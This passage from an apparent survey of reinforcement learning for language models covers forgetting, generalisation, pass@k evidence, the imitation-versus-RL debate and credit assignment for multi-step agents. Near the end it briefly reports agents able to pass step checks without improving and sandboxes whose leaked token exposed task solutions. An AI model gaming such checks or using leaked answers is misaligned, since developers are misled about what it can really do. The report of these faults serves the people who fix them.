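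The proposed reason is that many different policies can solve the same task, and a model that learns from its own successes moves to one near its original policy. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.1, and is otherwise wrong. If it exactly imitates its own correct answers, it will write A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. Its divergence from the original policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is then $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$. If it imitates an expert who always writes B, the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)\approx2.30$. Both policies are always right, but the second has changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient leads to the always-correct policy closest to the original.

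Forgetting did follow this kind of change. The best predictor was the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of weight change accounted for at most 58% in the small experiment.

In that experiment, a network that could also recognise clothing learned to label digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. The researchers found the set of correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour, and fine-tuning on it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. The examples therefore didn't have to be fresh to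 limit forgetting, as long as they were close to what the network already did.

Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger change on the new task damages old abilities, and they had not tested the largest models.

### Generalisation

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with different rules, which the prompt stated. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In street navigation, the model learned to use compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

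| Test with new rules | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card results are the share of games solved, and the navigation results are the share of correct steps. Reinforcement learning did better every time, but the comparison doesn't show which part of it helped, because the method combined the model's own attempts, a reward, and the chance to revise an answer after feedback from a verifier. It also depended on some initial fine-tuning, which taught the model to write answers in a stable format.

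Fine-tuned models may have failed for the simpler reason that they had learned to ignore instructions that never changed during training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failures in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A Qwen model fine-tuned on correct moves solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none in which the commands had new names, such as "1" for up. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored the answers as if the old names still applied, the model solved 93%. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names.

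Giving the commands random names in the training examples raised success with new names to 84–92%. When the examples also included written reasoning, success rose to 97–100%, compared with 55–76% for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning also did better on most harder puzzles, although a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning solved 37% of card games with five cards, compared with 23% for fine-tuning.

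This comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning baseline was weak in places, and the Llama version solved only 43% of even the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. Lin and colleagues also took the written reasoning from a model they had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the amount of data matters too. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct answer per question did worse. But the comparison was unequal, because reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each question.

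When the researchers then fine-tuned on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, the gap nearly closed. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, which the model also learned to imitate, closed the rest. The researchers suggest that many wrong answers still contain useful steps. Larger datasets also included more examples of rare solution methods, which the models then used more often on other tasks.

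The study also varied the source of the training answers, using the same questions and only correct answers each time. Training on answers from a version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning worked better than training on answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Mixing the two worked better still. Training on the best large dataset, which took 90% of its answers from the reinforcement-trained version, worked better than reinforcement learning itself.

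Some of these differences may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model that imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, far worse than guessing. It probably gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

Hou et al. and Lin et al. show that imitation can generalise just as well as reinforcement learning. However, their best datasets relied on models that had already learned from fresh attempts, so their results don't show that developers could have done without those attempts.

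### Using a model's own attempts in simpler ways

On-policy supervised fine-tuning keeps the fresh attempts but removes most of the other parts of reinforcement learning. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used it to make models reason more briefly in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026). They started from GRPO and removed the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the division by the standard deviation. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and below a length limit, and 0 otherwise. Training then amounted to imitating the current model's short, correct answers.

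Across five mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%, while its average token use fell from 10,178 to 2,186. A 7-billion-parameter model used 70% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 72.8%. Each training step took about half the time and memory of the more complex methods. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to training on the model's own current answers. The reward still matters because it determines which answers the model imitates, but training didn't need to make failed answers less likely.

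On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to combine its specialist models, also trains a student model on its own attempts. A teacher model can therefore correct the student's mistakes, much as the expert does in DAgger, and it gives a signal for every token instead of one number for the whole attempt. But this method alone doesn't reward the student for finding a better solution than the teacher's.

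In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its context. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) describes recent work in which this teacher trains the student on the student's own attempts. For example, the flight assistant could grade its own clicks after seeing the correct itinerary. The improvement comes from the extra information, and the student still learns from situations it actually reaches.

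However, sampling from the model does not always add anything. *One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 worked mathematics solutions. At each position in a solution, the model samples 256 possible next tokens. Each sample earns 1 if it matches the recorded token and −0.1 otherwise. Average mathematics scores were 1.2 to 2.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for four models, and 8.6 points higher for a fifth.

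Ming and colleagues take these gains as evidence for the value of on-policy data, but they are better evidence for changing how much weight each token gets in training. The text before each sampled token still comes from the recorded solution, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. On average, the recorded token counts in proportion to the probability that the model samples it, and this average could be calculated exactly without sampling. The method therefore largely removes the extra weight that fine-tuning gives to unlikely tokens.

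### When a fixed dataset does as well or better

Preference training allows a direct test of the data's source, because the same judge can compare responses from any model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models with DPO, using either responses from an existing dataset or the model's own. One preference model labelled both sets. The table shows each model's win rate against reference responses, adjusted for length, after one round:

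| Model | Before training | Existing responses | Model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Only Llama-3, the strongest of the three at the start, did better with its own responses. But after Zephyr had trained for one round on existing responses, a second round on its own responses raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for another round on existing responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that models first need varied examples and later need high-quality ones. A weak model's own responses may all be poor, so choosing between them provides little information about what a good response looks like. Zhao and colleagues' survey similarly distinguishes outside examples, which can introduce behaviour that a model rarely produces, from the model's own attempts, which help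 it improve in situations it already reaches.

In experiments in seven European languages, Zhang and colleagues found that a model improved more from training on its own responses than on another model's. They had EuroLLM-9B write 64 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained it with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. It improved in 10 of 14 comparisons, by up to 3.6 points. When the responses came from aya-3B and were scored by the same reward model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. However, aya-3B is smaller and scored lower in every language, so its responses may have helped less because they were worse.

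The study also found that training a model on its own responses doesn't always prevent forgetting. When aya-3B was fine-tuned on only its highest-scoring responses, its results got worse in every language, by more than 10 points in Italian. This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' results, but the learning rate for fine-tuning was 40 times the rate for DPO, and the larger steps could have moved the model further from its starting point.

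In a small test in Danish, generating new responses throughout training did not help. DPO on responses that EuroLLM-9B had written before training improved its score by about 0.6 points. Online DPO, which used new responses, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training amplified the reward model's biases. They call the result only suggestive, because the online version had 16 responses per prompt instead of 64.

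Generating responses also takes a lot of compute. With 20,000 prompts and 64 responses to each, one model generated 1.28 million responses per language, or almost 9 million for seven languages. Developers only have to do this once for a fixed dataset, like the one used to train PCL-Reasoner-V1.5, but an online method has to generate new responses for every run.

### Matching the explanations to the results

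The gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one best explains why online training beat DPO on summaries, since nobody supplied new human judgements. It doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. That result depends on how much training changes the model, and a suitable fixed dataset can also keep the change small.

Much of the generalisation advantage of fresh attempts in the early comparisons came from narrow instructions and too few fine-tuning examples. Later studies removed that part of the advantage by improving the data. Fresh attempts have another advantage when a verifier runs programs or checks completed bookings, because they can reveal facts missing from any existing record. The results for Zephyr suggest that a model that rarely produces a good response should start with outside examples and move to its own attempts once it has improved.

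## How much does reinforcement learning add to what prediction already taught?

Reinforcement learning can raise a test score by making a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, or by letting it solve problems it couldn't before. In published experiments on small language models, most of the gain is in reliability. But a long task can become solvable for the first time when a model gets more reliable at each step. In some controlled experiments, models have also combined familiar steps into solutions they had almost never produced before.

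### What pass@k can show

Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, to separate new ability from greater reliability. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. In practice, researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts contain a correct one:

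$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. If we measured only pass@1, we would miss that the model no longer solves the second problem.

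It is harder to interpret a problem that the base model fails in all $k$ attempts and the trained model then solves, because no finite number of failures shows that the base model had no chance of solving it. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 256 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 1.16%. After 64 failures, the same calculation gives a limit of 4.6%.

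An unlimited $k$ wouldn't help either. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any answer. So a "new ability" can only mean one that the earlier model didn't show within a practical number of attempts.

Lucky guesses are another problem. Answers on AIME, the competition used in many of these evaluations, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

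### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of pass@k in this dispute. It compares publicly available models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. For mathematics, the starting models were base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in questions about images, although the starting models there had already been tuned to follow instructions.

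To check for lucky guesses, researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning.

The researchers also tested how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions itself. On two AIME problems, it gave them about the same probability as it gave its own more typical solutions. This fits the idea that training selected from what the model could already write, but two problems are very little evidence.

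In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training continued. Pass@256 fell partly because trained models give less varied answers. But when the researchers raised the sampling temperature to restore the variety, the trained model still fell behind the base model at large $k$.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$ tested. In this comparison, imitating a stronger teacher expanded what the model could do, while reinforcement learning did not. However, the teacher had gained much of its own skill through reinforcement learning.

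Yue and colleagues received a runner-up award for best paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They described their result as a limit of current methods and left open whether much more training could overcome it.

### Evidence from 2026 that training mostly adds reliability

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematical model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29.

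This result is less striking than it sounds. The researchers had chosen the problems because the original model failed a single attempt in which it always picked the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, it already solved them in 23.5% of attempts on average, and it solved 60% of them within four attempts. The 29 problems show that one failed attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do, but they were too easy to show whether reinforcement learning can help with problems that a model almost never solves.

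Scoring answers on format as well as correctness can also overstate the gain from reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment by Du and colleagues, another small model's score rose from 5.0% to 17.5% after a short period of reinforcement learning when answers had to be both correct and in the required format. The score changed much less when format didn't count.

The researchers identified features inside the network that training had strengthened, many of which concerned formatting and the start of new steps. When they strengthened these features in the original model, without any reinforcement learning, it scored 19.2%. Longer training did more, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps.

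*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points after reinforcement learning, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the model solved 19 of them within 64 attempts instead of 20. A difference of one problem is far too small to show that training narrowed the model's abilities.

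The ten problems that the base model never solved are more informative, because the trained model didn't solve any of them either. But even if training had given the model a 20% chance of solving each one, it would still have had an 11% chance of solving none. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, which was reasonable given limited money, but acknowledges that longer training of a different kind might do better.

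### Evidence that training can go further

Cai and colleagues used a three-round curriculum to get a learning signal from problems where every attempt in a group fails. At the start of each round, they sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, then used reinforcement learning on a wider set chosen to include enough problems the model could sometimes solve.

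Across five models, curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these. The totals imply that the curriculum models also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved. The difference between 226 gains and 38 losses is large, though some problems would change status by chance in any repeated test.

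The cause of the improvement is less clear. The researchers didn't report a version trained only on the teacher's solutions, so we can't separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning. The test conditions may also have lowered the original models' scores. One of these models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% of them within 256 attempts. The larger model of this type discussed earlier scored 72.6% on the same competition. If a limit on answer length caused the low score, part of the gain may have come from learning to answer within that limit.

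The average for ordinary reinforcement learning also combines very different results for different models. The training raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on all three tests, by 24 points on one of them, and lowered it for a Llama model on all three. Whether this kind of training narrows a model's abilities seems to depend on the model.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. They trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language with rules for rewriting strings. For example, one rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". During pretraining, the model saw only examples that applied one rule at a time.

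In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. It received a reward of 1 only if the final symbol and the format were correct, but the steps in between could be invalid. On harder problems, even the shortest solution was too long to write out one rule at a time.

At the two highest levels of difficulty, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step instead of going through "bc". These shortcuts became more common than single-rule reductions only after about 12,500 training iterations, so a short run would have missed most of the effect.

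Repeatedly imitating successful attempts worked faster at first but then stopped improving. The model trained this way also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The researchers attribute this to imitation copying everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes. Exact imitation of successes would also gradually make such steps rarer, so the methods probably differ in how quickly and cleanly they remove them in practice.

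What the model could learn from reinforcement learning depended on its pretraining data. When the data rarely contained several reductions in a row, the model never reliably learned the shortcuts. Making individual reductions more common didn't fix this. The model apparently had to be pretrained on sequences of steps before it could learn to compress them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one part of a circuit at a time. At four levels where this method would exceed the length limit, the model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts. Every success used at least one valid shortcut, and the model also learned a related shortcut that the training problems had never required.

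These problems were hard because of the length limit. The fine-tuned model solved 39 out of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, so it might have solved many of the others if allowed to write more. It gained a shorter method, which is still a real ability because any agent has limited time and text, and because nobody had shown the model the combined steps.

### Search agents and PASS@(k,T)

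An agent's chance of success also depends on how many actions it can take in each attempt. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", an agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If it is allowed only one search per attempt, more attempts won't help much.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore use PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts with at most $T$ rounds of interaction in each. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call their base model, but it had already been trained to follow instructions, so it was not a pure predictor.

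The researchers made two new versions of the model using the same 200 training questions, half of which needed two separate searches and half two chained searches. One version imitated a single expert session for each question. The other used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Neither was trained on mathematics, which served as a control. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt on the search questions:

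| Type of question | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on chained searches. With one attempt, the starting model succeeded slightly more often than the model trained with reinforcement learning (36.3% compared with 33.5%). The trained model moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Zhai and colleagues note that this pattern is the opposite of the one Yue and colleagues found.

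Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, and a net gain of four is weak support for that conclusion. If training made no real difference and each of these six questions was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Including the questions with separate searches gives ten gains and two losses. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so there may be a small real effect on search in general.

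After imitation training on search questions, the model solved five more of the mathematics problems used as a control, and still solved all those it had solved before, although nobody had trained it on mathematics. If an unrelated ability can appear to improve by five questions, we shouldn't read much into a gain of four.

There was also only one full training run of each kind. The final reinforcement-trained model solved 81 chained questions, but a version saved shortly before the end of training solved 78, only one more than the starting model. Even when the starting model failed 64 times, its true success rate may have been a few per cent.

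The comparison with imitation is stronger. On chained searches, the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model didn't, while the reverse was true of only one. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Both models trained on the same questions, but imitation used 200 demonstrations built from a fixed template, while reinforcement learning used about 16,000 attempts. In 64 attempts at a test question, the imitation-trained model tried an average of 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained model may have done worse because its demonstrations were too uniform.

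On each of the five questions gained through training, the starting model found the paragraph with the linking name but failed to use the name properly in its next search. The trained model made nearly the same first search, then copied the name directly into the next one. The researchers describe this as giving more weight to strategies the model already had.

This suggests why both sides of the dispute can be right about the same result. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so no practical pass@k test would record a success. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but in practice this gives it a new ability to complete the whole task.

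### Two older cases: Go and Minecraft

Outside language, two projects show how much reinforcement learning's contribution depends on the task. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned the board game Go without human games. It began with random moves and played against itself. Before each move, it used its neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The network then learned to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner.

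For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the player that used it was weaker. The self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, overtook it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

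A model that predicts experts' moves more accurately can still play worse than one that has learned from results. The chess experiment showed that a predictor trained on weak players' games can outplay them by averaging out their mistakes, but AlphaGo Zero found strategies that did not appear in any human games.

Go is unusually suitable for this kind of learning. A program can simulate the game perfectly, and every game has a winner, even when both players move at random. A player facing an equal opponent wins about half the time, so it has both successes and failures to compare. Most tasks for language models don't have these advantages, because random tokens would almost never produce a working program or a valid proof.

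Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things, is closer to that situation. In 2022, OpenAI's Video PreTraining project recorded about 2,000 hours of people playing the game, along with their key presses and mouse movements. A model learned from these recordings to infer a player's actions from the video alone. The researchers used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of online videos, then trained a policy to imitate the players.

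The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach this policy to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled human more than 20 minutes. The policy received rewards for each item needed along the way. An untrained network given the same reinforcement learning received almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably, which is the first step. After reinforcement learning, a policy that had first imitated general play and then been fine-tuned on the early game made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

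Without the additional fine-tuning, the agent learned through reinforcement learning to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the iron. The researchers thought this was because the imitation-trained policy almost never smelted iron by chance. Rewards could strengthen the earlier steps because imitation had already made them likely enough.

### How much of the credit belongs to imitation?

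Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that language models are much closer to the Minecraft case than to Go. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning has a large practical effect, but holds that imitation, including both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, contributes vastly more.

One argument that reinforcement learning adds little is that it provides much less information than imitation. Imitation gives the model a target for every token, while reinforcement learning may give only a single mark of right or wrong for an attempt of many thousands of tokens. Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning used half of the computing power for training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

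Another way to compare imitation and reinforcement learning is to measure how far each narrows down the possible outputs. Training that raises the probability of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$ contributes $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ "bits of selection". In Byrnes's made-up example, imitation raises the probability of solving a task from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation therefore contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. The 322 bits imply a starting probability of about $10^{-100}$, which is plausible for random tokens.

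Byrnes also points out that models still reason in text that people can mostly read. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable, so if reinforcement learning had transformed the models, we would expect their text to have drifted much further from human language.

One reader of the post objected that some information matters much more than the rest. Pretraining teaches a model countless facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, whereas a general improvement in reasoning might take very little information to describe. Byrnes largely agreed, but replied that pretraining teaches more than facts. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with "so I'm going to put on my coat" has learned something about pursuing goals.

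Another reader asked why companies would devote 20% or more of their computing power to reinforcement learning if it were so inefficient. Byrnes responded by rewording a heading to refer to the information each method conveys rather than its contribution to ability. Someone else added that companies should allocate computing power according to what the next unit would achieve. Pretraining is now so large that further increases bring only small improvements, so a less efficient method can still be a better use of additional computing power.

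A third reply was that readable reasoning may be weak evidence, because a model's internal methods could change a great deal while its text stays readable. Similarly, mathematicians can have an insight that they can't put into words at first and still write it up in ordinary language. Byrnes accepted that text could stay readable with some new internal methods, but maintained that it couldn't after a complete transformation.

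Byrnes is probably right that most of the information in a language model comes from imitation, but this doesn't tell us what share of its ability does. In the 20-step example above, reinforcement learning raises the chance of success from $10^{-20}$ to 36%, which is about 65 bits instead of 10. Byrnes replies to cases like this that a random policy would be even less likely to complete a longer task, so imitation would still have contributed more. That may well be true, but the result then depends on which task we choose and on using random output as the baseline.

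When a result needs both imitation and reinforcement learning, there is no single correct way to say what percentage each contributed. In Minecraft, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing without imitation, and imitation alone rarely got far towards the pickaxe. We can only measure the effect of removing one method or adding more of it, and that effect will differ between tasks.

### What AI proofs add

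The most impressive evidence of what prediction and reinforcement learning can achieve together is in mathematics, where language models trained with both have recently produced new results on famous open problems. One is the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Another is the Jacobian conjecture, about when a function built from polynomials has an inverse that is also built from polynomials.

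Byrnes writes that the model's reasoning on the Jacobian conjecture apparently wasn't released, so mathematicians were still puzzled about how it had found the answer. But mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the result on unit distances using concepts they already had. Byrnes took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had added fairly little to the ideas the model had absorbed from people, whereas self-play had replaced centuries of human knowledge about Go. A reader replied that human discoveries also often come from one small new idea that rearranges familiar ones.

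A proof alone can't establish how much reinforcement learning added, because it doesn't show how likely the model was to find each step before that training. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem with the same tools, human guidance and computing power. Even if it failed, they would know only that it hadn't succeeded within the number of attempts they ran, which is the usual limit of pass@k.

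## How are agents trained for tasks of many steps?

When a model answers a maths problem, it writes one response, which a program can mark immediately. An agent that books a flight, repairs a code repository or folds laundry takes dozens of actions, and each one changes what it sees next. The reward usually comes only at the end and doesn't show which actions helped. Attempts are slow because the agent has to wait for the website, the tests or the robot's arm. Many real environments can't be reset after a failure, or don't indicate whether the attempt succeeded. Developers therefore build artificial environments for agents to practise in, and still rely heavily on imitation.

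### Which of 50 steps earned the reward?

Suppose the flight assistant takes 50 steps, and its only reward is 1 for a correct booking. At step 12, it can check the baggage rules or skip them. The booking is correct 60% of the time if the assistant checks and 20% if it doesn't. Whatever it chooses, the result also depends on luck, such as whether a fare sells out. The assistant checks half the time, so it succeeds in 40% of attempts. The other 49 steps offer two options each, such as closing a banner now or later, but these choices don't affect whether the booking is correct.

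Because GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, a successful booking reinforces the baggage check and the 49 irrelevant choices equally. The effects on the irrelevant choices cancel out over many attempts, but not reliably in a small group. Suppose the assistant makes eight attempts, and each option at each step appears in four of them. For an irrelevant choice, the four attempts with one option will differ from the four with the other by at least two successes 28% of the time. About 14 of the 49 irrelevant choices will therefore look important by chance, while the attempts with the baggage check will lead by at least two successes only 55% of the time.

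With 128 attempts, there is a more than 99% chance that the check will lead by at least 20 percentage points, and only about one irrelevant choice will show a gap that large. But the assistant will have taken 6,400 actions to learn about one choice.

If we knew the value of each state, we could find the important step much sooner. Suppose the chance of success is 0.4 before step 12, 0.6 after checking and 0.2 after skipping the check. If we credit each step with the change in this chance, checking gets +0.2, skipping gets −0.2, and the irrelevant choices get 0. Checking gets the same credit even if the fare later sells out and the booking fails.

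*GraphHCA* (2026) measures a step's credit by the change in the logarithm of the success probability, which is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ for checking and $\log(0.2/0.4)\approx-0.69$ for skipping. Success conditioning would multiply the probability of checking by the same ratio, 0.6/0.4. A step therefore gets positive credit if it is more common in successful attempts than in all attempts.

One way to estimate these values is to return to each state and let the model finish the task several times. Estimating a 40% chance of success with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 24 continuations, so evaluating all 50 states of one attempt would take 1,200. A learned value function avoids these continuations, but training one the size of a language model takes a lot of compute, and there are few successes to train it on. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)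 instead has the language model judge the steps after the outcome is known.

Step-level estimates can also be worse than no estimate, because what follows a step depends on later actions and on chance. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each estimate by the share of the variation in returns that comes from the action itself. At step 12, the variance of the outcome is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, and the choice of action accounts for $0.2^2=0.04$ of it. A simple version of the calculation would give the estimate from a single attempt a weight of 1/6 at this step and a weight of zero at the irrelevant steps.

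*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the weight by how improbable each step's response was under the model. Both methods improved on their baselines in simulated households and shops without extra attempts. The second study used models of only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about large agents.

Another option is to reward progress along the way. If a task has five parts and the agent gets each right half the time, it completes all five in only 1 of 32 attempts. A group of eight attempts then contains both a success and a failure 22% of the time. A check after the first part would separate better attempts from worse ones in 99% of groups. *TRCA* (2026) scores individual steps against written criteria. However, an agent can learn to pass the checks without getting better at the task.

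### Building somewhere to practise

A training environment needs a state that a computer can run, rules for how actions change it, feedback for the agent and a way to verify the result, according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) says a critical bottleneck is the shortage of environments that are both verifiable and easy to produce in large numbers.

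Language models now build many of these environments themselves. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a database holds the state, the agent acts through tools written in Python, and a program checks the outcome. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a similar process that can start from just the words "flight booking":

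1. A language model designs a database, fills it with invented records, and writes tools for searching and changing them.
2. A program works out which tools need the output of others, and samples a sequence of calls that fits together.
3. The system creates starting records that make this sequence possible, adds distracting ones, and writes the customer's request and a verifier.
4. Automatic checks confirm that the reference solution runs, and that the verifier accepts the finished database and rejects the untouched one.
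5. Models attempt the task several times, and the developers discard it if no attempt succeeds.

Running the environments is also a large job. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter codepointer, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to train and test its Kimi K3 model. A sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next action, so Moonshot built a system that can save a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49. A paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. The system can also copy a finished sandbox so that a judge can test the result without altering the original.

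Technical faults can distort training. If a sandbox crashes and the attempt scores zero, training penalises the model for something it may not have caused. The K2-Horizon developers discard the whole group of attempts when this happens, because long attempts crash more often and keeping only the surviving ones would bias the sample towards short attempts. They also found that an access token in their sandboxes had accidentally let agents read private repositories containing solutions to the tasks.

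If every update waits for the longest attempt, processors sit idle. For long agent tasks, the K2-Horizon system therefore keeps generating while the weights change, so different versions of the model may write different parts of one attempt. It corrects for the differences between the versions' token probabilities, and drops any attempt with a token from a version more than five updates old.

### Early experience

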